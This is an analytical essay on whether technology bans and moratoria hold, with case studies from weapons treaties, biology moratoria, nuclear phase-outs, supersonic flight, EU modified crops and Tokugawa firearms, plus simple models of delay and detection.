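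A weapon should be hardest to restrain when it is both attractive and easy to hide. Nuclear weapons are extremely valuable, but restraint has held fairly well, probably because a programme takes years and is hard to hide. Restraint on blinding lasers has also held, probably because few armies wanted them badly, even though a secret design would be easy to hide.

Soviet leaders spent heavily on biological weapons, which is puzzling if the weapons were of so little use. They may have valued them more than Nixon did, or feared a secret American programme. Whether a treaty holds depends on how useful a weapon looks to the government that might cheat, and other governments may misjudge this.

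A ban can also fail because countries leave it openly and within its rules. Finland and Poland gave six months' notice before leaving the mine-ban convention, so better inspections would not have kept them in. Mines are also simple to make, so a country can return to them soon after it changes its mind. A former nuclear programme takes much longer to revive, which gives other states more time to offer protection or threaten sanctions.

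### Judging a particular technology

Four weapons are too few to establish a general law, but they suggest that anyone considering a proposal to stop a technology should find out how many parties could build it, how far ahead the leader is, and whether the others could detect a violation.

The number of developers has an uneven effect. Suppose the leader gives up and each remaining developer independently has a 5% chance of succeeding each year.

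| Developers still working | Chance that at least one succeeds in a year | Mean wait |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40% | 2.5 years |
| 5 | 23% | 4.4 years |
| 3 | 14% | 7 years |
| 2 | 10% | 10 years |
| 1 | 5% | 20 years |

Persuading one of ten developers to stop adds only two or three months to the average wait, while persuading one of the last two adds ten years. An agreement can therefore seem futile as its first members join, but become very effective once only one or two capable developers remain outside it.

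These numbers hold only if the developers are equal and independent. If one of the ten is six months from success, the date depends almost entirely on that developer. And if the followers rely on the leader's published results, designs stolen from it, or its proof that the technology works, they will slow down when it stops, so the delay will be longer than the leader's measured lead. Stopping has much less of this effect once the leader has shown that the technology works. After August 1945, for example, doubt about whether an atomic bomb was possible could no longer deter scientists.

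Whether an agreement can survive a member who is tempted to cheat depends on how easily others can detect the cheating. If inspectors have a chance *d* of discovering a secret programme each year, and the programme takes *T* years, the chance that it finishes undetected is (1 − *d*)^*T*. With a 20% yearly chance of discovery, a seven-year project, the average Hymans found for early nuclear programmes, has a 21% chance of staying hidden, and a 17-year project has about a 2% chance. With a 5% yearly chance of discovery, those chances rise to 70% and 42%. Anything that slows the work, such as chip export controls, also gives inspectors more time to find it.

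Detecting a violation achieves nothing unless other states are willing to respond, with measures that range from sanctions to air strikes on reactors. American officials suspected from 1980 that the Soviet Union was violating the Biological Weapons Convention, but the Soviet weapons programme continued for another decade. The treaty on superintelligence that some campaigners propose would face the same difficulty. Its members would have to agree in advance on what counts as a violation and how to respond, because a developer close to success might need only a few more months.

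## Whether scientists' own moratoria hold

Scientists who agree to suspend their own work can refuse to fund, publish or hire a colleague who carries on, but they cannot send inspectors or impose sanctions. In a small field, they usually know who is able to do the work. Since 1974, biologists have called for several moratoria, and governments have taken over some of them. Solar geoengineering is a less clear example, because the researchers wanted to go ahead and other people objected.

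### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join genes from different species, making recombinant DNA. The biochemist Paul Berg had combined bacterial genes with DNA from a monkey virus that can cause tumours. A colleague, Robert Pollack, worried about what would happen if such DNA got into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut, and Berg agreed to hold off. In 1973 other researchers put a gene for antibiotic resistance into *E. coli*, which copied it. On 26 July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter in *Science* asking scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments until an international conference had assessed the hazards.

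The request was not legally binding, and many scientists protested. Even so, everyone observed the moratorium, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. It lasted seven months. In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and decided, though not unanimously, that the work should resume under strict rules. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded most of the research, issued guidelines in 1976 and could withdraw funding from anyone who ignored them.

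The delay produced both safety rules and a protective technology. When work resumed, researchers had to match their precautions to the risk of each experiment. The riskiest permitted work required airlocks and protective clothing. Some experiments also required a weakened strain of *E. coli*, of which only about one bacterium in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. The microbiologist Roy Curtiss and his team built such a strain soon after Asilomar.

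The danger turned out to be slight. NIH relaxed the guidelines considerably from the late 1970s. Berg (2004) writes in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* that hundreds of millions of experiments have caused no documented harm to public health. The moratorium probably prevented few accidents, if any. Berg thinks its main benefit was public trust, which scientists earned by raising the alarm about their own work and letting journalists watch them argue. He adds that they avoided restrictive national legislation.

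If Berg is right, the moratorium may have sped up the technology overall, since a hostile law could have delayed biologists by far more than seven months. But he led the effort, and nobody can know what Congress would have done without it. The new guidelines did not win everyone's trust, either. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and MIT, suspended some of the research there.

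Commercial interest in the technology predated the rules. *Science* published the letter in July 1974, and Stanford University applied for a patent on the basic technique that November. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (2025) describes a tension between safety concerns and commercial hopes already present in the early experiments. The rules later influenced which version of a product came first. In *Invisible Frontiers* (1987), Stephen Hall recounts the race to make human insulin in bacteria. A Harvard team working with natural human genes had to use a high-security laboratory in England. The company Genentech and its partners won the race in 1978 after building the gene chemically, which the guidelines restricted much less.

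The moratorium was fairly easy to keep because it covered only some experiments, was set to end with a conference, and most participants expected to go back to work. The guidelines have lasted much longer, though NIH's *Request for Comment* (August 2026) proposed replacing them with a policy that would cover all biohazards and reduce paperwork for low-risk research.

### Influenza transmission research

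H5N1 bird flu has killed nearly half of the people known to have caught it, but it does not spread easily between humans. In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, produced altered viruses that could spread between ferrets. Supporters said such work would help the world prepare for a pandemic, while critics feared that an accident or misuse could start one.

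On 20 January 2012, 39 influenza researchers announced a voluntary 60-day pause. It covered only experiments likely to make H5N1 more transmissible in mammals and work with the live viruses that could already spread between ferrets. The signatories wanted time to explain the benefits of the research and to let governments review their rules. At Asilomar, by contrast, scientists still had to decide whether to resume work at all.

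The World Health Organization recommended extending the two-month pause until authorities had settled the safety conditions. In October the pause's leaders, Fouchier, García-Sastre and Kawaoka, argued in *The Pause on Avian H5N1 Influenza Virus Transmission Research Should Be Ended* that some countries had met the conditions and that it was unreasonable to make all researchers wait until every government had decided. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* recounts that the original signatories and one newcomer ended the pause in January 2013, after a year.

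The changes were modest. Canada required its highest level of containment for such viruses, but Dutch advisers found the existing conditions in Rotterdam adequate. *Flu transmission studies could resume soon* (Devitt, 2013) reports that in February 2013 NIH introduced a new framework for vetting the experiments. Journals published both disputed papers during the pause, so it did not keep the original findings secret.

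The next pause came from a funder, the US government. On 17 October 2014, after mishaps with anthrax and bird flu at government laboratories, it stopped funding selected "gain-of-function" work on influenza, SARS and MERS. The term covers any change that gives an organism a new or stronger ability, but in this dispute it means making dangerous pathogens more harmful or contagious. Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research* reports that the pause affected 21 projects and that officials later exempted 10 of them. Researchers abroad who relied on American grants, including Fouchier, also had to wait.

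The government lifted this pause on 19 December 2017, after more than three years and a 1,000-page assessment of risks and benefits. Officials then had to apply eight criteria before funding such work, including that no safer method could answer the same question equally well. CIDRAP's *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance* quotes the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch's objection that this criterion could be too easy to meet. Only a dangerous experiment can prove that a particular strain could evolve to spread between ferrets, so a researcher who asks that question will always meet it. The NIH director, Francis Collins, said the new policy was not a particularly significant change.

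The reach of the 2014 pause also depended on definitions. NIH funded a project at the Wuhan Institute of Virology that combined parts of different bat coronaviruses. Some critics argue that the pause should have covered it, while others reply that the modified virus was no more transmissible than the original. NIH reportedly concluded that the project fell outside the rules, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025).

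A stricter policy was due to take effect in May 2025, but the incoming Trump administration suspended it, as Reason (2025) reports. An executive order that month ended federal support for dangerous gain-of-function research in China and other "countries of concern", and suspended it elsewhere until officials wrote a new policy, which was due within 120 days. In June NIH told grant holders that it would accept no requests for exceptions, a stricter position than in 2014. Forty organisations, in a letter led by the American Society for Microbiology, protested that suspending dozens of grants was hampering work on treatments and diagnostics, according to ASM (2025).

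The replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), came more than 14 months after the order. It bans federal funding for research likely to make a biological agent dangerous in any of seven ways, if serious harm to society could result. A new independent body will review borderline projects. Scientists who fail to recognise and report prohibited work can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports that agencies plan to implement the policy in mid-November. Cobb (2026) notes in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* that projects flagged in 2025 stay suspended until agencies have finished their guidance and review arrangements.

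The new policy's prohibition still covers only federally funded experiments, although institutions that receive federal life-science money must report experiments of the same kind that they support from other sources. About a quarter of American research on human pathogens takes place in the private sector, by one estimate that the Congressional Research Service cites. Officials acknowledge that stopping privately funded experiments would require legislation. Researchers could also move to countries with looser rules, where the experiments might continue with fewer precautions.

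Each of these stops lasted longer than first suggested or ended in a permanent rule. That partly fits Heninger's observation that temporary bans are hard to lift, but the 2012 and 2014 pauses did end, and the same teams prepared to resume the same kind of work. Nobody has measured how much the field lost during these stops.

### Human reproductive cloning

In February 1997, Scottish researchers announced the birth of Dolly, a sheep cloned from an adult cell. Within days, President Bill Clinton barred federal funding for human cloning and asked private researchers to hold off too. Later that year, the main federation of American biology societies adopted a voluntary five-year moratorium. Many countries, including Britain in 2001, then passed laws against human cloning, though the United States still has no federal law against cloning a person with private money.

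In nearly three decades, nobody has confirmed the birth of a cloned human. In 2002 Clonaid, a company linked to a religious group that believes aliens created humanity, claimed to have cloned a baby girl but never produced evidence. Scientists have cloned mice, cattle, dogs and, in 2018, monkeys. In 2013 researchers in Oregon made cloned human embryos and took stem cells from them, but did not try to start a pregnancy.

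Safety was a strong reason not to clone people. Dolly was the only lamb from 277 attempts, and many cloned animals die before or shortly after birth. A doctor trying to clone a person would need many women willing to donate eggs or carry pregnancies that would mostly fail. Better techniques would weaken that objection but would not create much demand. As Sandberg argues, the ban has probably held because few people want clones. Some people pay an American company about $50,000 for a clone of their dog, but an infertile couple can usually have a child by less alarming means.

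The halt to human cloning has lasted, but it is a poor test of whether scientists can restrain themselves. Their five-year moratorium expired long ago, and because laws, safety concerns and public revulsion also discourage cloning, it is hard to tell whether the scientists' promise still matters.

### Heritable genome editing

Changes to an embryo's genes are passed on to its descendants. CRISPR made gene editing cheap and fairly easy after 2012. In March 2015 a group of scientists and ethicists that included Berg and David Baltimore, who had both signed the 1974 letter, urged colleagues not to attempt heritable editing in patients. That December the organisers of an international summit in Washington declared its clinical use irresponsible until researchers had resolved the safety questions and society broadly agreed that a given use was appropriate.

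The statement had no legal force and no expiry date. National laws were stricter. In *Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing* (2020), Françoise Baylis and colleagues found that 75 of the 96 countries with relevant policies prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, and none expressly permitted it. Since the end of 2015, Congress has used spending bills to stop the US Food and Drug Administration from considering applications for such treatments.

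In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that twin girls had been born from embryos he had edited to make them resistant to HIV. A third child was born in 2019. He had not made exactly the change he intended, and doctors already had safer ways to prevent infection. Scientists around the world condemned him, a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison, and China later made implanting edited embryos a crime. A Russian biologist, Denis Rebrikov, announced similar plans in 2019, but the health ministry called them premature and he did not carry them out.

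Scientists disagreed about what to do next. In 2019 eighteen of them proposed a moratorium of fixed length, perhaps five years, after which each country could make its own decision under agreed conditions. Others preferred to set out a path to safe clinical trials. In May 2025 three organisations representing researchers and companies in cell and gene therapy called for a ten-year international moratorium. Their members work mainly on treatments that make changes to a patient's own cells that children do not inherit, so a scandal over edited babies could damage a field in which they have a large stake.

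Several companies moved in the opposite direction that year. Preventive, in San Francisco, announced nearly $30 million in funding to study whether embryo editing could be safe. Its backers included Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Manhattan Genomics and Bootstrap Bio also planned to develop the technology. Preventive said it would not attempt a pregnancy until research had shown the technique to be safe. A company can keep such a promise and still weaken the restraint, because its investors eventually need a product and it can choose a country that allows one.

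The public is also less hostile to changing babies' genes than to cloning. In a 2018 Pew Research Center survey, 72% of Americans thought it appropriate to change a baby's genes to treat a serious disease present at birth, though only 19% approved of doing so to raise intelligence. Medical demand is limited because most couples at risk of passing on a genetic disease can already test their embryos and choose a healthy one. Far more people might want gene editing if companies could offer protection against common diseases.

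### Mirror life

Many of the molecules in living things come in a left-handed and a right-handed form, and life uses only one form of each. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that such an organism might escape the immune defences of people, animals and plants, and that natural predators might be unable to check its spread. They asked scientists not to create one and funders not to pay for attempts. Some of the 38 had worked towards mirror cells.

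Nobody can yet make a mirror bacterium, and the scientists who called for a halt thought that doing so was at least a decade away. Stopping therefore required little sacrifice, since no company had a product to withdraw and few people had built careers on the goal. The scientists still wanted research on mirror molecules to continue, because the body breaks these molecules down slowly and they may make good drugs.

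When scientists continued the discussion in Paris and Manchester in 2025, they found it harder to agree on how early to stop. Some wanted to rule out making a mirror ribosome, the machinery that makes proteins, because it would bring mirror cells much closer. Others thought it too useful for medicine to give up. The US government settled part of the matter in July 2026, when a footnote to its new policy included creating mirror organisms in prohibited gain-of-function research. Wain-Hobson welcomed the footnote in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, a commentary for a group that campaigns against risky virus research.

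The scientists' appeal became a condition of American federal funding after about 19 months. The restraint is still untested because nobody can yet build a mirror organism. It will be harder to maintain if progress in drug-making and synthetic cells allows an ordinary laboratory to build one. Bostrom expects neglected technologies to get easier to build, and this applies strongly here because researchers have good reasons to develop most of the components anyway.

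### Solar geoengineering

Scientists informally held back from research on cooling the planet long before anyone cancelled an experiment. AI Impacts dates the idea to 1974 and says Nobel laureate Paul Crutzen broke a scientific taboo on the subject in 2006, when he published an essay in favour of research. The informal norm thus lasted about three decades, although concern about global warming was also much weaker for most of that time.

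The Harvard project SCoPEx would have released up to about two kilograms of mineral dust from a balloon, some 20 kilometres up, to measure how the particles behaved. In 2021 its researchers planned to test the balloon over northern Sweden without releasing anything. The Saami Council, which represents an Indigenous people of the region, objected along with environmental groups, and the project's own advisory committee recommended postponing the flight. Harvard ended the project in March 2024 without ever having flown the balloon.

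The cancellation applied only to Harvard. In 2025 a British government research agency committed about £57 million to a programme on cooling the climate that includes small outdoor experiments, and the Israeli-American company Stardust raised $60 million to develop reflective particles. The start-up that had released sulphur dioxide over Mexico kept selling "cooling credits" to the public. Opponents may have delayed one set of measurements by years, but they did not stop work in the field.

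The work also moved to other groups. The Harvard group had an outside advisory committee and intended to publish its results, while a private company has commercial reasons to keep its methods secret. The British programme has public oversight, so not all of the later work was less open. Still, people who stop the most open project in a field may find the next one harder to influence.

### Demand, laboratories and disgust

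The cases differ in who wanted the result and who could produce it.

| Case | Demand | Who could do the work | Main objection | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Very strong in science and industry | Many laboratories | Accidental release | Work resumed after seven months |
| Transmissible influenza | Mostly from researchers and health agencies | A few specialised laboratories | Accident or misuse | Two pauses ended, then a US funding ban |
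| Human cloning | Weak | Fertility clinics with skills from animal cloning | Harm to the child, and disgust | No confirmed birth |
| Heritable editing | Limited but growing | Many laboratories and clinics | Harm to the child and to later generations | One known defector by the end of 2025 |
| Mirror life | Almost none for a whole organism | Nobody yet | A possible catastrophe | Untested |
| Solar geoengineering | Large public benefit, smaller private profit | States and some companies | Side effects and political conflict | One project stopped, others continued |

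The record best fits the explanation that moratoria hold when demand for the technology is weak. Scientists and investors expected the most from recombinant DNA, which had the shortest moratorium, and the least from human cloning, which has stayed undone the longest. Having few capable laboratories seems to matter less. Cloning skills are widespread, whereas only a few teams did the disputed influenza work, and they resumed it twice. Researchers in a small field can agree to a moratorium more easily, but they can also agree to end it.

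Disgust probably helped restrain cloning and embryo editing, though it has not stopped companies from investing in embryo editing. It cannot explain the restraint on mirror life, which rests on fear of a disaster. Cloning combines weak demand, disgust and serious safety problems, so it is impossible to tell which has mattered most, and six cases are too few to separate these causes.

Who decides when research resumes also matters. Berg doubted that the Asilomar model would work for embryo research and other disputes in which people hold irreconcilable moral views. He was probably right that scientists could not settle such disputes by themselves, but a moratorium can last longer when the dispute remains unsettled. In 1975 scientists could lift their moratorium once they agreed on safety rules, whereas the 2015 statement on embryo editing also required broad agreement in society, which may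 never come.

### After one defector

He Jiankui's experiment looks like strong support for the postponement argument. Scientists had asked everyone to wait, and within three years he went ahead anyway. The moratorium failed in 2018 if one defector is enough to end it.

Yet from his announcement to the end of 2025, nobody confirmed another birth from a deliberately edited embryo outside his experiment. If new defectors had appeared at random at an average rate of one a year, the chance of seeing none in those seven years would have been e^(−7), or about 0.1%. At one a decade, it would have been about 50%. The record is therefore hard to reconcile with frequent defections but compatible with occasional ones. Secret births would escape this count, though a scientist who wants fame or a company that wants customers has a reason to announce success.

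The response from He's colleagues and government probably helped deter imitators. He lost his university post and was imprisoned, and his results gave other doctors little reason to copy him. He had also shown that creating gene-edited babies was possible, but most specialists already believed that, so his experiment gave potential imitators less new information than the first atomic bomb had.

If scientists defected at an average rate of one a decade, the proposed ten-year moratorium would have a 63% chance of at least one breach. That risk could be acceptable for embryo editing. Each breach would do serious wrong by putting a few children at risk, but doctors could monitor them and governments could punish those responsible. A transmissible virus or a mirror bacterium could spread far beyond the laboratory that made it, so the same rate of defection would be much too high. A moratorium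 on those needs legal backing, control over materials and some way to find private work. Neither a voluntary promise nor a rule about federal grants can provide any of these on its own.

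## Whether legal bans on commercial technologies last

A law can stop companies that would never agree to a voluntary moratorium. But if a product already has customers, they and its makers have a reason to fight the law. Nuclear power, supersonic airliners, genetically modified crops and firearms in early modern Japan all had buyers when governments restricted them. In each case the end of the restriction and the return of the technology have separate dates, because an industry may take decades to rebuild after a single parliamentary vote repeals a ban.

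### American reactors

In AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, Jeffrey Heninger imagines telling someone in 1978 that no new nuclear power plant would be built in the United States until 2023. The listener would probably expect a catastrophe, such as a nuclear war or an economic collapse, but there was none. In 1973 the Atomic Energy Commission had forecast that reactors would supply 55.8% of American electricity by 2000, but the share has been about 20% since the late 1980s. Heninger thinks regulators kept adding requirements until new plants were no longer profitable, and the economy grew anyway, though probably more slowly.

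He admits that his dates are not quite fair, because they compare the start of work on one plant in 1978 with the opening of another, Vogtle 3 in Georgia, in 2023. Work on Vogtle 3 began in 2013, so the gap between construction starts is 35 years. Many reactors begun before 1978 also opened in the 1980s.

No federal law banned new reactors, and regulation was only one of the industry's problems. After the 1973 oil crisis, demand for electricity grew much more slowly than utilities had planned for, and high interest rates made large projects expensive. Utilities were cancelling orders before the accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979. Even with lenient regulation, there would probably have been few new plants in the 1980s. Heninger's case therefore shows how long an industry can stall, but not how much of the stall was due to regulation.

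The long gap then made building reactors harder. Vogtle's two new reactors cost around $35 billion, more than twice the original estimate, and opened about seven years late, partly because the companies and workers had little recent experience. South Korea kept building and largely avoided such increases. France also built steadily, but its costs still rose, so practice alone does not keep reactors cheap.

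Heninger also argues that innovation did not simply move abroad when it slowed in America. Two of China's most novel reactors are based on an American experiment and a German demonstration plant that both started running in the 1960s. He thinks clusters of expertise are hard to rebuild elsewhere, which makes it easier to prevent an invention than to stop people from copying an existing one. That is a good reason to expect lower replaceability for new designs than for finished ones. But China now has more reactors under construction than any other country, so the American slowdown did not stop the spread of nuclear power.

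### Four European exits

Italians voted against nuclear power in 1987, the year after the Chernobyl accident, and the last reactors closed by 1990. A later government tried to bring nuclear power back, but voters rejected it again in June 2011, three months after the Fukushima accident. On 23 September 2026 the Senate gave final approval, by 81 votes to 51, to a new law intended to bring it back. According to Pagella Politica's *Che cosa prevede la nuova legge sul nucleare approvata al Senato* (2026), the law gives the government 12 months to write the rules but doesn't authorise any plants or choose any sites. The energy minister has suggested that the first plants could start in 2033 or 2034, while the national energy plan puts them at around 2035, according to Teleborsa's *Nucleare, il Senato approva in via definitiva il ddl delega* (2026). If one starts in 2034, Italy will have gone 44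 years without producing nuclear power. Even that date may be optimistic, because Italy still has no national store for its existing radioactive waste and none of the places judged suitable would take it.

In 2003, Belgium passed a law to close its nuclear reactors after 40 years and end nuclear generation by the end of 2025. Dir.bg's *Белгия заплаши да национализира атомните централи в страната* reports that in 2022 the government, worried about electricity supplies, agreed with the owner, Engie, to run the two newest reactors until 2035, and that parliament repealed the law in May 2025. The other five reactors closed between 2022 and 2025, two of them after the repeal. The law lasted 22 years, but no reactors closed under it for the first 19, and the repeal came too late to keep most of them open.

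The Belgian state now wants to buy all seven reactors. The negotiators missed their target dates for a deal, late September and 4 November 2026, and World Nuclear News' *Belgian nuclear power plant negotiations extended* (2026) reports a new date of 12 December. Only two reactors, and possibly a third, may be fit for longer operation, according to The Brussels Times' *Belgian government and Engie miss second deadline for nuclear reactor takeover deal*.

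Switzerland's ban on new nuclear plants is still in force. In 2017, 58% of voters approved an energy law that forbade new plants from 2018 but allowed existing ones to run as long as they were safe. Parliament voted in June 2026 to lift the ban. Opponents needed 50,000 signatures to force a referendum and submitted more than 131,800, according to Le News' *Swiss parties submit referendum to preserve ban on new nuclear power plants* (2026). Voters will decide on 28 February 2027.

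Even if Switzerland lifts its ban on new nuclear plants, none may follow. No concrete plans existed when parliament voted, and according to Infobae's *El Parlamento suizo aprueba el plan para permitir nuevas centrales nucleares* (2026), any future permit will require guaranteed financing in advance. Blick's *Rösti muss zittern* cites a cost of up to 43 billion francs for one plant. *Abstimmung am 28. Februar 2027* (2026), published by the anti-repeal campaign Nein zu neuen AKW, quotes the head of production at the utility BKW as saying that new plants are unrealistic under present conditions. The campaigners chose that quotation because it helps them, but BKW ran a nuclear plant until 2019 and has no obvious reason to disparage the technology. If she is right, the ban is delaying nothing at present, though the ban itself may be why nobody has prepared a project.

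An earlier Swiss moratorium gives some support to the second explanation. In 1990 voters approved a halt on new nuclear plants that lasted until 2000. Utilities applied to build three plants in 2008, and the government suspended the applications after the Fukushima accident. So companies returned once the law allowed it, though it took them eight years.

A 2002 German law barred new nuclear plants and limited the lives of existing ones. A later government extended those lives in 2010, but reversed the extension months later, after the Fukushima accident, and shut eight reactors almost at once. The last three reactors closed in April 2023. The ban is still in force, the former operators have said they do not want to restart the plants, and demolition is under way.

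### What Germany's exit cost

Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated the cost of closing the reactors in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (2022). They used hourly data to estimate how each power station would have run after 2011 if the reactors had stayed open. Coal plants and imports had replaced most of the lost electricity. A 2019 draft put the cost at about $12 billion a year, most of it from roughly 1,100 additional deaths a year due to air pollution. The switch also added tens of millions of tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. The published version lowered the cost to between €3 billion and €8 billion, still far more than their highest estimate of the savings from avoiding accidents and nuclear waste.

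Supporters of the phase-out object to the comparison because the study assumes that Germany would have built just as much wind and solar power with its reactors still running. The energy economist Claudia Kemfert, among others, has argued that nuclear plants hold renewables back. If the promise to close the reactors helped win political support for renewables, the phase-out should be credited with some of the pollution they prevented. Carbon dioxide from European power stations also falls under an EU-wide cap, so extra emissions in Germany may have been partly offset elsewhere.

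These objections could lower the estimate, but it would still include deaths near coal plants in the years just after 2011, when new wind farms could not yet have replaced the lost nuclear power. The objections matter more for later years. Germany's coal generation fell in 2023, partly because of weak demand and more imports, even though the last reactors closed that April. The harm was probably largest at the start and then declined.

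Whatever the exact figure, costs like these mean that the phase-out was not futile, any more than the DDT ban was in Kelly's account.

### Supersonic flight over land

Congress stopped paying for Boeing's supersonic airliner in March 1971 over its cost, noise and possible damage to the atmosphere. Two years later the Federal Aviation Administration banned civil supersonic flight over American land, citing sonic booms. The government had flown supersonic jets over Oklahoma City for six months in 1964, and about a quarter of residents surveyed said they could not learn to live with the noise.

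In June 2025, President Trump ordered the FAA to repeal the ban on supersonic flight over land by 3 December that year, according to National Law Review's *FAA Proposes New Framework for Supersonic Overland Flight*. The agency published a proposal on 2 July 2026, seven months after that deadline. It accepted comments until 17 August and must still write a separate noise standard for take-off and landing. Free Times' *FAA Moves to Lift 53-Year-Old Ban on Supersonic Flights Over Land* (2026) reports that the FAA hopes to finish both by mid-2027. If it does, the ban will have lasted 54 years.

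The proposed rule would replace a speed limit with a noise limit. According to National Law Review's *FAA Proposes to End Ban on Overland Supersonic Flights*, an aircraft could exceed the speed of sound over land if its boom's pressure at the surface did not exceed 0.11 pounds per square foot. Concorde, the British and French airliner, produced nearly 2 pounds per square foot, so it would still be barred from flying over America at full speed. One way to comply is to fly where the atmosphere bends the boom back upward before it reaches the ground. Boom Supersonic, an American company, demonstrated this in early 2025, but it works only slightly above the speed of sound. The supersonic flight that the rule would allow is therefore much slower than the kind America banned.

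Boeing had hoped to carry passengers in the late 1970s. An airliner designed for the new rule might do so in the early 2030s, for a total delay of a little over fifty years.

Concorde's history suggests that the American ban on supersonic flight over land was only part of the reason supersonic airliners died out. Airlines could fly Concorde at full speed over the ocean, and British Airways and Air France did so from 1976 to 2003. Only 14 aircraft entered airline service. They burned several times as much fuel per passenger as a jumbo jet, and no manufacturer built a successor. Pan Am and TWA gave up their options to buy Concorde in January 1973, before the ban took effect, although they knew that the FAA had proposed one. The Soviet Union let its supersonic airliner fly over land, but the plane carried passengers on only 55 flights before the service ended in 1978. In the 1990s NASA and Boeing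 studied an airliner that would fly supersonic only over water, but they dropped it, largely because of its likely cost.

But ocean routes are an imperfect control, because the ban also made the ocean business smaller. An airliner's maker must recover a large development cost through sales. Suppose, for illustration, that the cost is $20 billion. If the maker can sell 100 aircraft for ocean routes, the price of each must include $200 million of that cost. If flights over land raise sales to 400, the share falls to $50 million. A ban on some routes can therefore make an aircraft unaffordable on all of them.

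The 1973 rule applied to quiet supersonic aircraft as well as loud ones, so engineers had little commercial reason to reduce the sonic boom. NASA and its partners showed in 2003 that reshaping an aircraft could soften the boom. If the rule had set a noise limit instead, a company might have sold a quiet supersonic business jet in the 2010s. On that assumption, the ban accounts for perhaps ten to twenty years of the delay, and fuel costs, maintenance costs and a small market account for the rest. This estimate is rough, but the ban could have caused a fifty-year delay only if a supersonic airliner would have been profitable in the 1970s, and Concorde is strong evidence against that.

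### Modified crops in the European Union

The EU approved an insect-resistant maize for cultivation in 1998 and then approved no more genetically modified crops for almost six years. No law declared a moratorium, but several governments said they would block new applications until the EU had rules on labelling and tracing. The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization, which ruled in 2006 that the delay had broken trade rules. The pause had already ended in May 2004, when the EU approved a modified sweetcorn for import.

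European farmers still grow only one genetically modified crop commercially, a maize approved in 1998, and nearly all of it is in Spain and Portugal. The area planted peaked at about 150,000 hectares in 2013 and has fallen since, while farmers elsewhere plant around 200 million hectares of modified crops. The EU approved a modified potato in 2010, but the German company BASF withdrew it two years later and moved the headquarters of its plant biotechnology business to North Carolina. In 2015 the EU allowed member states to ban cultivation on their own territory, and more than half did so for all or part of it. Protesters had also destroyed field trials in several countries.

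Europe still imports tens of millions of tonnes of soya a year for animal feed, most of it genetically modified. The restriction on genetically modified crops therefore fell on European growers and seed companies, and shoppers could still buy pork from pigs raised on modified feed. This is an important reason the policy has been easy to keep. If the EU had barred the feed as well, meat prices would have risen and farmers would have demanded a change.

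Since then the dispute has moved to gene editing, which can alter a plant's own genes without adding any from another species. The European Court of Justice ruled in 2018 that the strict rules for modified crops also covered edited plants. In December 2025 negotiators for the EU's governments and Parliament agreed on terms for a law that would exempt many edited plants, provided the changes could also have come about through conventional breeding. Plants edited to tolerate herbicides would stay under the strict rules. If European farmers eventually grow edited plants widely, genetic engineering will have arrived despite the ban, but not in the form of the modified crops that people opposed in 1998.

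### Guns in Tokugawa Japan

Portuguese traders brought firearms to Japan in 1543, and within decades Japanese armies were using them in huge numbers. Noel Perrin's *Giving Up the Gun* (1979) gives the popular account of what happened next. Perrin argues that Japan largely turned from guns back to swords under the Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled from 1603, partly because warriors despised a weapon that let a peasant kill a nobleman. Japan did not take up firearms in earnest again until American warships arrived in 1853. Perrin hoped readers would see this as a precedent for nuclear disarmament.

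Later historians have corrected much of the story. The shoguns licensed gunsmiths and controlled production but did not abolish guns, and domain armies kept theirs. David Howell shows in *The Social Life of Firearms in Tokugawa Japan* (2009) that guns were common in the countryside, where farmers used them to kill or frighten off the boar and deer that ate their crops. Officials registered these weapons and tried to limit their use, with mixed success.

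Peace explains much of the rest. Japan fought no major war between 1638 and the 1850s, so armies bought fewer guns and had little reason to improve them. The matchlock stayed in use long after European armies had replaced it. The case is therefore good evidence that a technology can stop improving for two centuries when nobody needs it to improve, but it does little to show that a government can make people give up a weapon they want. Kelly and Maas both rightly count it as a restriction that lasted for generations, but it restricted who could make and own guns, which remained in Japan throughout.

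### Why lifting a ban is not enough

| Technology | Legal position in late 2026 | Position of the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power, Italy | Parliament has approved its return, but plants need further rules | No reactors since 1990 |
| Nuclear power, Belgium | Phase-out repealed in 2025 | Two of seven reactors running |
| Nuclear power, Switzerland | Ban on new plants stands until at least the 2027 vote | Old reactors running, no new project |
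| Nuclear power, Germany | Ban stands | No reactors since 2023 |
| Supersonic airliners over US land | Replacement of the ban proposed | No supersonic airliner in service anywhere |
| Modified crops, EU | Pause ended in 2004, but states may opt out | One crop, mostly in Spain |

None of these industries has yet recovered after the law changed. The Italian and Belgian changes are too recent for a fair test, but the EU's pause ended more than twenty years ago, and the industry there has clearly not recovered.

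During a ban, skilled people retire and suppliers close or move to other work, so the first company to return pays for training and mistakes that its predecessors already paid for. It may also doubt that the law will stay changed, because a reactor takes a decade to build and runs for sixty years, and a country might hold fifteen elections in that time. Italy reversed course in 2011 just as utilities were preparing to return to nuclear power, and an investor who remembers that will want a higher profit or a state guarantee before trying again.

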